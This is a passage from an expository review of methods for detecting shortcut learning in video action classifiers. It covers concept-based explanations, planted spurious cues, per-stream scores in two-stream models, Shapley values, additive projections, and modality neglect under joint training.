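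The method is also slow. It takes about two hours on a powerful graphics card to produce a four-second video, whereas Vasu and colleagues fit their masks to a clip in 11.7 seconds. Keeping the first frame probably also makes static shortcuts harder to find. If the original clip begins on a fairway, the generator can't easily replace the grass with a kitchen floor.

### Decisions through named concepts

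DANCE, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, changes the classifier so that its decisions are easier to explain. It keeps a trained video network and adds two layers. The first converts the network's features into scores for named concepts, and the second uses only those scores to choose the action. The contribution of concept $i$ to class $c$ is its score $z_i$ multiplied by a learned weight:

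$$\text{contribution}_{c,i} = W_{c,i}\, z_i.$$

To find concepts that represent movement, Lee and colleagues track people's joints in short sections of the training videos and group similar sequences of poses. The other concepts are objects and scenes, which GPT-4o generates from the names of the actions. A video-language model then estimates how strongly each object or scene is present in a training clip. For a golf clip, DANCE might show how much a swinging pose, a club and a golf course each contributed to the prediction, whereas a saliency map would only highlight areas of the picture.

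In one example, DANCE labelled a cricket shot "table tennis shot" largely because of the concept "table tennis club". When Lee and colleagues set that concept to zero, the prediction became correct. In a user study, more than 70% of responses rated DANCE's explanations as more helpful than each of three alternatives. The participants did not judge whether the explanations helped them find a faulty model.

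The cost in accuracy was small. The table compares DANCE with an ordinary classifier built on the same video network.

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | DANCE |
|---|---|---|
| KTH | 89.7% | 91.1% |
| Penn Action | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| HAA-100 | 73.5% | 70.7% |
| UCF101 | 88.4% | 87.5% |

DANCE's explanations also let a person correct the classifier without retraining it. On the SCUBA version of UCF101, the classifier detected a relevant movement in volleyball clips but gave it a weight of zero. Changing this weight and those for golf and tennis swings raised accuracy from 77.7% to 82.0%. The gain may be smaller on clips not used to choose the changes.

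The fixed vocabulary limits which shortcuts DANCE can reveal. Its movement concepts describe human poses, so none represents a camera pan or the path of a ball. GPT-4o suggests objects and places that usually accompany an action. These should include the golf course but probably not the black bars around a video.

A cue may affect the prediction even if no concept represents it. If the camera usually pans during a golf swing, the layer that scores the swinging pose could learn to respond partly to the pan. The explanation would then include a swing when the camera only panned. DANCE also explains the new classifier, so an auditor can't assume that an existing one works the same way.

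### Planting a shortcut to test the explanations

Researchers can test whether an explanation reveals a shortcut by training a model to use one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this with still images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They added a cue to the training images of one class in three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, assessing knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. The cue was a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

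They then checked that the model used it. For a class $c$ trained with the cue,

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\hat{y}(\mathbf{x} \text{ with cue}) = c \;\big|\; \hat{y}(\mathbf{x}) \neq c\big).$$

A model's score is the chance that adding the cue to an image from outside the class changes the prediction to that class. Models with scores above 0.85 counted as relying on the cue, and those with scores below 0.1 counted as normal.

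When the researchers knew about the tag and examined images that contained it, saliency maps highlighted the tag, but the maps also highlighted it for normal models. The table shows how similar two kinds of gradient map were to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical.

| Task | Kind of map | Model that uses the tag | Normal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
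| Bone age | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | Plain gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knee X-rays | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dog breeds, the plain gradient map resembled the ideal map more closely when the model did not use the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless the auditor has a normal model for comparison. The maps did not reliably reveal the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

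Adebayo and colleagues also tested a concept method called TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a user-supplied concept. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when given those concepts, with fewer false alarms than the maps, but it failed on the blur. When given only legitimate concepts, its results did not distinguish the faulty model from the normal one.

In a separate experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some had been warned about possible spurious cues. People who had not been warned gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made them more cautious but not enough to reject the model. Among people who had been warned, only those shown TCAV explanations gave it a median rating below 3.

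Auditors who suspect a particular cue can add or remove it and measure how the prediction changes, as the spurious score does, and an explanation adds little to that test. To discover an unknown cue, they need an explanation that draws their attention to it when they don't know what to look for, and the methods did worst at this.

Later results are somewhat more encouraging. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations of normal and faulty models, and argues that some methods may help to detect unknown cues. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) addresses shortcuts that appear in different places in different images. It combines saliency maps with maps of the objects in each image and summarises the results over many images. These summaries revealed reliance on shortcuts that barely affected accuracy.

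Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, do something similar with sound. They extract the parts of recordings that explain a classifier's decisions, have audio-language models describe them, and use another language model to find recurring themes for a person to check. They tested the method on datasets with and without spurious correlations, so the results can show false alarms as well as successes.

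There seems to be no published equivalent for video action classifiers. The basketball study investigated a cue that was already suspected. The stepping-backward case was a discovery, but nobody knew the model's full set of shortcuts, so it can't be used to estimate how many the method misses.

A planted test for video would need a dynamic cue as well as a static one. Researchers could add an artificial pan to every golf clip in the training data, train a second classifier with the same pans spread evenly across all classes, and explain both classifiers' predictions on the same clips. Vasu and colleagues' motion mask might keep the same frames for both classifiers, since the pan and the swing happen together. A counterfactual video could reveal more if the first classifier classified a clip as golf when the camera panned and nobody swung a club.

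## Whether separate streams make a model easier to audit

Auditors can use masks, counterfactual videos and planted shortcuts on any video classifier. If the classifier has separate streams, they can also look at each stream's scores before the model combines them, which is simpler.

### Reading the scores

Suppose someone walks across a golf course without playing. The appearance stream gives golf 0.95 and walking 0.05, while the motion stream gives golf 0.18 and walking 0.82. Late fusion averages the scores to 0.565 for golf and 0.435 for walking, so the classifier wrongly predicts golf.

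Because averaging only adds and scales the scores, the gap between the two labels splits exactly into one part for each stream:

$$S(\text{golf}) - S(\text{walking}) = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(0.95-0.05)}_{\text{appearance: } +0.45} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(0.18-0.82)}_{\text{motion: } -0.32} = 0.13.$$

The motion stream gave the right label the highest score, but the appearance stream outweighed it. An auditor can see this without editing the clip, so the result can't be an artefact of editing. The auditor could also list every test clip on which the streams disagree. If many show people doing other things on golf courses, the colour frames are the obvious place to look for a shortcut. The auditor couldn't make this comparison with a one-stream classifier, even if its final scores were the same.

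Some models that merge features allow a similar split. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *BalanceBenchmark*, compare training methods for models with several inputs. They note that if a model joins the streams' features $\Phi$ end to end and applies a single linear layer, its class scores are

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = W_{\text{app}}\Phi_{\text{app}} + W_{\text{mot}}\Phi_{\text{mot}} + b.$$

Each stream again contributes its own term. The terms are harder to interpret than late-fusion scores, because moving a constant from one term to the other changes no prediction. Auditors should therefore compare a stream's term for one clip with its average over many clips.

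The weight a model learns for each stream is a poorer guide to how much the model relies on that stream, because the stream's influence also depends on the output that the weight multiplies. A motion stream that gave every class the same score could have half the weight and never change a prediction. *A Heterogeneous Two-Stream Framework for Video Action Recognition with Comparative Fusion Analysis* (Rahaman, 2026) reports learned weights of 0.507 for colour and 0.493 for flow on the UCF11 dataset, and 0.554 and 0.446 on UCF50, and interprets them as the streams' contributions.

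### Several cues in one stream

In the walking clip, separating the streams shows that the error came from the appearance stream, but not what in the colour frames caused it. It could be the grass, a flag or the walker's visor. The motion stream has the same problem, because its score does not distinguish the person's movement from a camera pan.

The same cue can also appear in both streams. Parallax, for example, can outline a row of trees in the optical flow, so the trees are visible there as well as in the frames. If both streams have learned to associate the trees with golf, both will score golf highly, and a list of clips on which the streams disagree will omit this one. This is a serious weakness because separate streams are most useful for auditing when they disagree.

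Knowing which stream an error comes from can narrow the search for the shortcut. In the 2014 design, the appearance stream receives a single frame, so its errors can't be due to a camera pan or any other dynamic cue. This isn't true of I3D, because its appearance stream receives 64 frames and can detect a pan from their colours alone.

Cross-stream fusion usually removes the exact split between streams. In SlowFast and RTNet, features from one pathway enter the other partway through the network, so a late appearance feature may depend on both inputs. To learn what each stream contributes, an auditor has to change the inputs and observe the effect.

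### Removing one of two redundant streams

The simplest change is stream ablation. Consider an invented two-stream classifier with these accuracies on 100 equally common classes:

| Streams available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01 |
| Appearance only | 0.85 |
| Motion only | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Removing the appearance stream lowers accuracy by only 0.10, and removing the motion stream lowers it by only 0.05, because the streams are redundant. Appearance alone classifies 85% of the clips correctly and motion alone classifies 80%, so both must be right on at least 65% of the clips. On those clips, one stream can cover for the loss of the other. An auditor who saw only the two losses might wrongly conclude that neither stream matters much.

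The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with redundancy by averaging a stream's contribution over every order in which one could add the streams. Two streams have two orders. If $V$ is accuracy, the appearance stream's value is

$$\phi_{\text{app}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[V(\text{app}) - V(\text{neither})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[V(\text{both}) - V(\text{mot})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.84 + 0.10) = 0.47.$$

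The motion stream's value is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.79 + 0.05) = 0.42$. Together they make up the full gain of 0.89 over having neither stream.

Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, use Shapley values to compare the inputs of a model, and divide them by the model's full accuracy so that different models are comparable. They also define a cooperation score, which for two streams is

$$C = V(\text{both}) - V(\text{app}) - V(\text{mot}) + V(\text{neither}).$$

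In the example, the score is −0.74. A positive score would mean that the combined gain from the streams exceeds the sum of their separate gains. A strongly negative score is a sign of redundancy, which an auditor could not detect from the two ablation losses alone.

Neither the ablation losses nor the Shapley values identify the cues a stream uses. A model whose appearance stream recognises golf clubs and whose motion stream recognises swings could have the same four accuracies as a model whose streams both recognise golf courses. The ablation losses and Shapley values would then be the same for both models. An auditor could tell them apart by measuring the four accuracies again on clips with swapped backgrounds, where the second model should do much worse.

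The results also depend on what replaces the missing input. Hu and colleagues suggest using zeros when one input is missing. When both are missing, they use the accuracy of always predicting the most common class, because a model gives the same prediction for every all-zero input, and that prediction can depend on chance during training. In optical flow, however, zeros also represent a motionless scene filmed by a still camera, so a network might treat them as evidence for an action that involves little movement.

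Another option is to replace the missing input with one from a different clip. Hu and colleagues recommend measuring same-class and different-class replacements separately, because their effects can cancel out. If a golf clip receives flow from another golf clip, both streams still support the same label, but flow from a hockey clip makes them conflict, and the prediction shows which stream has more influence.

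Averages over a dataset can hide individual errors, so *Enhancing multimodal cooperation via sample-level modality valuation* (2023) computes Shapley values for single examples. A correct prediction scores the number of inputs the model received. If a wrong prediction scores zero, the walking clip scores 0 with appearance alone, 1 with motion alone and 0 with both. The motion stream's Shapley value is then 0.5 and the appearance stream's is −0.5, where a negative value indicates that adding the stream did harm.

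*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) combined Shapley values for a model's inputs with uncertainty intervals. These intervals could help with rare actions, where an estimate depends on only a few clips.

### Testing whether a model combines its inputs

Cross-stream fusion lets a model use combinations of appearance and motion, such as a hand moving back and forth where the teeth are, but the model may not do so. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, introduced a test for this called the empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP). It finds the closest approximation to the model's scores that is a sum of separate terms, one for each input, with no interaction between the inputs.

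For a two-stream model $f$, let $a_i$ and $m_i$ be the appearance and motion inputs of clip $i$. The test runs the model on every pairing of an appearance input with a motion input from $N$ clips, including mismatched pairs. The new scores for clip $i$ are

$$\hat{f}(a_i, m_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(a_i, m_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(a_j, m_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(a_j, m_k).$$

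The first term is the average score for these colour frames across all motion inputs. The second is the average score for this motion input across all colour frames. Subtracting the overall average avoids counting it twice. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive function has a smaller squared error over all pairs.

If the projected scores give much lower accuracy than the original ones, the model was using interactions between appearance and motion to classify the clips. If accuracy stays the same, an additive model could have done as well. The projection doesn't change the averaged scores of a late-fused model, which are already additive.

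Hessel and Lee first tried the method on artificial data designed so that the label depended on an interaction. A neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They then tested a transformer on two sets of questions about images, both designed to require the image as well as the question. Its accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on one set and from 60.3% to 41.0% on the other.

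The results were different for seven tasks that involved classifying or ranking social media posts from their images and text. On six of them, the projection made essentially no difference to the best model that could use interactions. On one sentiment task, such a model scored 80.9%, compared with 76.1% for a linear model, but it still scored 80.7% after the projection, so its advantage did not come from interactions.

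None of these experiments used colour and optical flow, so they don't show how often two-stream video models use interactions. Feichtenhofer, Pinz and Zisserman found that merging features by position barely changed accuracy on UCF101. This is consistent with little use of interactions, but it compares two different models. Applying the projection to a fused video model would test this more directly. With about 3,000 test clips, the full calculation would need 9 million predictions. When that takes too much compute, Hessel and Lee suggest using random samples of about 500 clips, each of which would need 250,000 predictions.

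An unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that the model has no interactions. Suppose a model gives golf a score of 1 when it receives both a fairway and a swing, and 0 otherwise. With equal numbers of fairways and streets, and of swings and walks, its projected scores are:

| Appearance | Motion | Original score | Projected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairway | Swing | 1 | 0.75 |
| Fairway | Walk | 0 | 0.25 |
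| Street | Swing | 0 | 0.25 |
| Street | Walk | 0 | −0.25 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the two sets of scores give the same predictions, even though the original rule requires a combination. Hessel and Lee found that additive scores can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible rules for one yes-or-no feature from each input, all except the two that depend on whether the features match. Additive scores do much worse when there are more features.

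A second problem is that a fused network may never have received mismatched pairs, such as a hockey player's frames with a golfer's flow. Its scores for these pairs may be erratic, but they still count towards the averages.

The projection is most useful to an auditor for approximating the split between streams that late fusion gives exactly. If it agrees with the fused model on nearly every clip, its first two terms show roughly how much each stream supports each label. The few clips where they disagree are worth checking for interactions between the streams. The projection can't distinguish shortcuts from legitimate rules, because a shortcut such as "grass means golf" can be additive and a legitimate rule such as matching a hand to the teeth can be an interaction.

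### Streams that joint training neglects

Simonyan and Zisserman trained their two streams separately. If both streams are trained together on one combined prediction, the model may learn to use one input and make little use of the other.

Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, compared joint and separate training on Kinetics. Their joint model, which merged the streams' features before a small classifier, reached 71.3% accuracy with colour and flow, compared with 72.6% for colour alone and 62.1% for flow alone. Adding flow lowered accuracy, although the joint model could in principle have matched the colour network by giving flow no weight.

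Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to overfitting, since joint models typically had higher training accuracy and lower validation accuracy. They also found that different inputs overfit at different rates. Their remedy, Gradient-Blending, adds a classifier for each stream alongside the shared one and gives more weight to those that generalise well and overfit little. It raised accuracy with colour and flow to 73.1%. They did not measure how much the joint model used each stream, so their results alone don't show that it neglected flow.

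Xu and colleagues describe a mechanism that would cause such neglect. With the usual training loss, the signal that corrects the score for class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_c} = p_c - \mathbb{1}[c = y],$$

where $p_c$ is the model's probability for that class and $y$ is the right label. If the fairway is enough to give golf a probability of 0.99, the signal for the golf score is only −0.01, and the motion stream learns little from the clip. A motion stream that trained alone and gave golf 0.40 would receive a signal of −0.60, which is 60 times as strong. A static shortcut could therefore both cause errors and prevent the model from learning the movement that would correct them.

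The clearest evidence for colour and flow comes from Du, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning*. They trained two-stream networks on UCF101 in several ways, froze each stream, and trained a linear classifier on its features. The table shows the percentage accuracy of those classifiers and the whole model. OGM-GE is a method that slows learning in the dominant stream.

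| Training | Colour features | Flow features | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, scores averaged | 77.08 | 74.99 | 86.8 |
| Joint, linear layer | 75.66 | 48.08 | 82.3 |
| Joint, small neural network | 75.65 | 51.89 | 80.0 |
| Joint, attention | 74.84 | 7.72 | 74.2 |
| Gradient-Blending | 74.91 | 44.49 | 83.0 |
| OGM-GE | 73.54 | 65.03 | 84.0 |

Joint training barely affected the colour features but badly damaged the flow features. With attention, the flow features were almost useless and the whole model was no better than colour alone, although a diagram of it would still show a two-stream network. Training the streams separately, which is the easiest design to audit, also gave the best overall accuracy on this dataset.

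Du and colleagues froze the separately trained features and trained only a joint linear layer on top. They tested each stream's part of that layer separately. The colour part scored 68.2% and the flow part 52.9%, although linear classifiers trained on each stream alone had reached 77.1% and 75.0%. A model can therefore underuse a stream whose features are good, and an auditor who tests only the features will miss this. A low score for one part isn't conclusive, since the parts were trained to be added together. But the whole model scored 84.4%, below the 86.8% from simple averaging, which suggests that it was not using all the useful information in the features.

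Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, measured how much trained networks use each input when the streams exchange features. They replaced the features arriving from one stream with their average over the training set, then measured how much accuracy the other stream's output lost. If $A$ is the normal accuracy of the colour branch and $A'$ its accuracy without information from the depth branch, the conditional utilisation rate of depth is

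$$u(\text{depth} \mid \text{colour}) = \frac{A - A'}{A}.$$

In one study, researchers tested a network that recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth, the distance of each point from the camera. They measured how much each branch relied on information from the other. The colour branch relied heavily on depth, at a rate of 0.63, while the depth branch gained almost nothing from colour, at 0.01. The experiment didn't involve optical flow, but the method would suit a network that exchanges colour and flow features.

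Wu and colleagues also gave both branches identical inputs. Many of the trained networks still relied much more on one branch, and the dominant branch varied from run to run. An imbalance in one trained model therefore doesn't show that the input it relies on more contains more information. An auditor should train the model several times before drawing that conclusion.

Later work found the problem in many settings. Xu and colleagues tested 17 remedies across seven datasets, and almost all improved on ordinary joint training. On UCF101, accuracy was 70.55% with flow alone, 78.60% with colour alone and 81.80% with ordinary joint training. The best remedy, which hides some of the dominant stream's features during training, reached 86.91%. When Xu and colleagues adjusted two of the methods on emotional speech videos, accuracy rose and then fell as the inputs' Shapley values, which estimate how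 much each input contributes, came closer together. An auditor shouldn't treat equal use as the target, since one stream may contain better evidence.

*AIM* (2025) reports that, on a set of videos with sound, several remedies still left each input's network less accurate than one trained alone. *Plug, Play, and Fortify* (2026) identifies colour video as the dominant input on UCF101 and proposes a module that improves accuracy when only flow is available.

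Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GeoBalance*, argue that the weaker input's features can deteriorate during joint training, which giving that input a larger share of the training signal may not repair. They track how far the classes are apart and how many directions the features vary in within a class. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance along direction $k$, the second quantity is approximately

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}.$$

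The measure equals 10 when variation is spread equally over ten directions and 1 when it lies along a single direction. Xiong and colleagues diagnose a collapse only when both quantities fall, because features that vary in few directions can still separate the classes well. They also warn that good accuracy on ordinary test data can hide a model's dependence on one input.

Separate streams help an auditor by making it easy to measure whether a model neglects one of them. But because a jointly trained model can neglect its motion stream, having one is weak evidence that the model uses motion.

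### Finer splits

If one stream contains several cues, a designer could divide the inputs further, for example by separating camera motion from the rest of the flow. The camera stream could receive only the eight independent values of a homography for each pair of frames. Eight values are too few to show the outline of a tree or a golfer, so a high golf score from this stream would have to come from the estimated camera path.

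The camera path can still contain information about the action. If an operator follows a sprinter, the speed of the pan indicates the sprinter's speed. The homography may also fit the motion of a person who fills most of the frame. The residual flow, which goes to the other stream, keeps the outlines of moving people and any parallax that the homography did not remove. A high score from the residual stream would therefore not rule out reliance on camera motion or scenery.

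Another design gives one stream the person and another the background. A high golf score from the background stream alone would be good evidence that the model can predict golf from the surroundings. But cutting the person out leaves a golfer-shaped hole, which reveals her pose. Filling the hole hides the outline but may leave artefacts. The designer also has to decide which stream gets the club. If it stays in the background, as in HAT, that stream contains part of what the label means. The person stream still contains the golfer's visor, and her position in the frame shows how the camera follows her.

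The separation also has to be complete. Zhou and colleagues added a person-only copy of the video to a network that received the full video, and the network still often chose the action associated with the background. For auditing, one stream would have to receive only the person and the other only the background.

A body-pose stream receives the positions of a person's joints over time. This input leaves out grass, clothing and most objects, so it isolates posture and movement better than optical flow does. Raw joint positions still contain camera motion, because panning shifts every joint by the same amount and zooming in moves the joints apart. Measuring positions relative to the hips and dividing by the person's height removes most of this, but it also removes the person's travel across the scene, which the model may need to distinguish walking from marching on the spot. A single pose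 is also static information, so a high score wouldn't show that the model used movement. Leaving out objects may also make a real golf swing hard to tell from a mimed one.

All three splits depend on another program to estimate the homography, the mask or the joints, and that program's mistakes can become cues. If a pose estimator often loses track of people who are upside down, missing joints could help a classifier recognise diving. The auditor would then see that the pose stream predicted diving correctly, but not that it did so using the estimator's failure.

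Adding streams also makes a model more work to audit. Shapley values for four streams, such as pose, objects, scenery and camera path, require measuring accuracy on 16 combinations of inputs, and all but one of those omit at least one stream. Unless the model was trained with missing inputs, some of the drop in accuracy could come from the unfamiliar input rather than from losing the information in the missing streams.

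An auditor can test how a one-stream model uses appearance and motion by replacing the background or changing the camera path. Separate streams make this easier because the auditor can withhold one input without having to make a convincing video from the rest. With late fusion, the auditor can read each stream's prediction without changing the input at all.

### A direct comparison

These studies do not directly test the central claim that separate streams make shortcuts easier to find. None of them plants the same shortcut in matched one-stream and two-stream models and compares how often auditors find it.

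The closest experiment, by Wu and colleagues, used images of handwritten digits. Each example paired a grey image with a coloured one, and the colour strongly indicated the digit in training but not in testing. The best single-input network scored 99.14%, while a network trained on both images in the ordinary way scored 45.26%. A training method designed to balance the two inputs raised this to 91.01%.

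In that last model, the branch for the grey image scored 99.16% on its own, well above the combined prediction. An auditor who looked at the branches separately would therefore have traced the errors to the coloured image, but could not have identified the colour as the cue this way, because that image also contained the digit's shape. The researchers measured accuracy and how unevenly the networks used the two images. They already knew about the colour and did not ask anyone to look for it, so the experiment can't show whether an auditor would have found it.

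In a test with video, researchers could add a spurious cue to the golf clips in the training data and train three models on that data: one with colour frames only, one with late fusion and one with cross-stream fusion. They would need to check that all three relied on the cue to a similar degree. Otherwise, auditors might find it more often in one model only because its effect there was stronger. The researchers should also train some models without the cue, as Adebayo and colleagues did. They should train each design several times, because reliance on a stream varies by chance.

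The choice of cue would matter as much as the choice of model. A small motionless logo appears in the colour frames but leaves almost no trace in the optical flow when the camera is still, so separate streams should help auditors locate it. An artificial camera pan appears across successive colour frames and in the flow, where it mixes with the golfer's movement. If auditors found the logo more often in the late-fused model but did no better with the pan, separate streams would be useful mainly for cues that appear in only one input.
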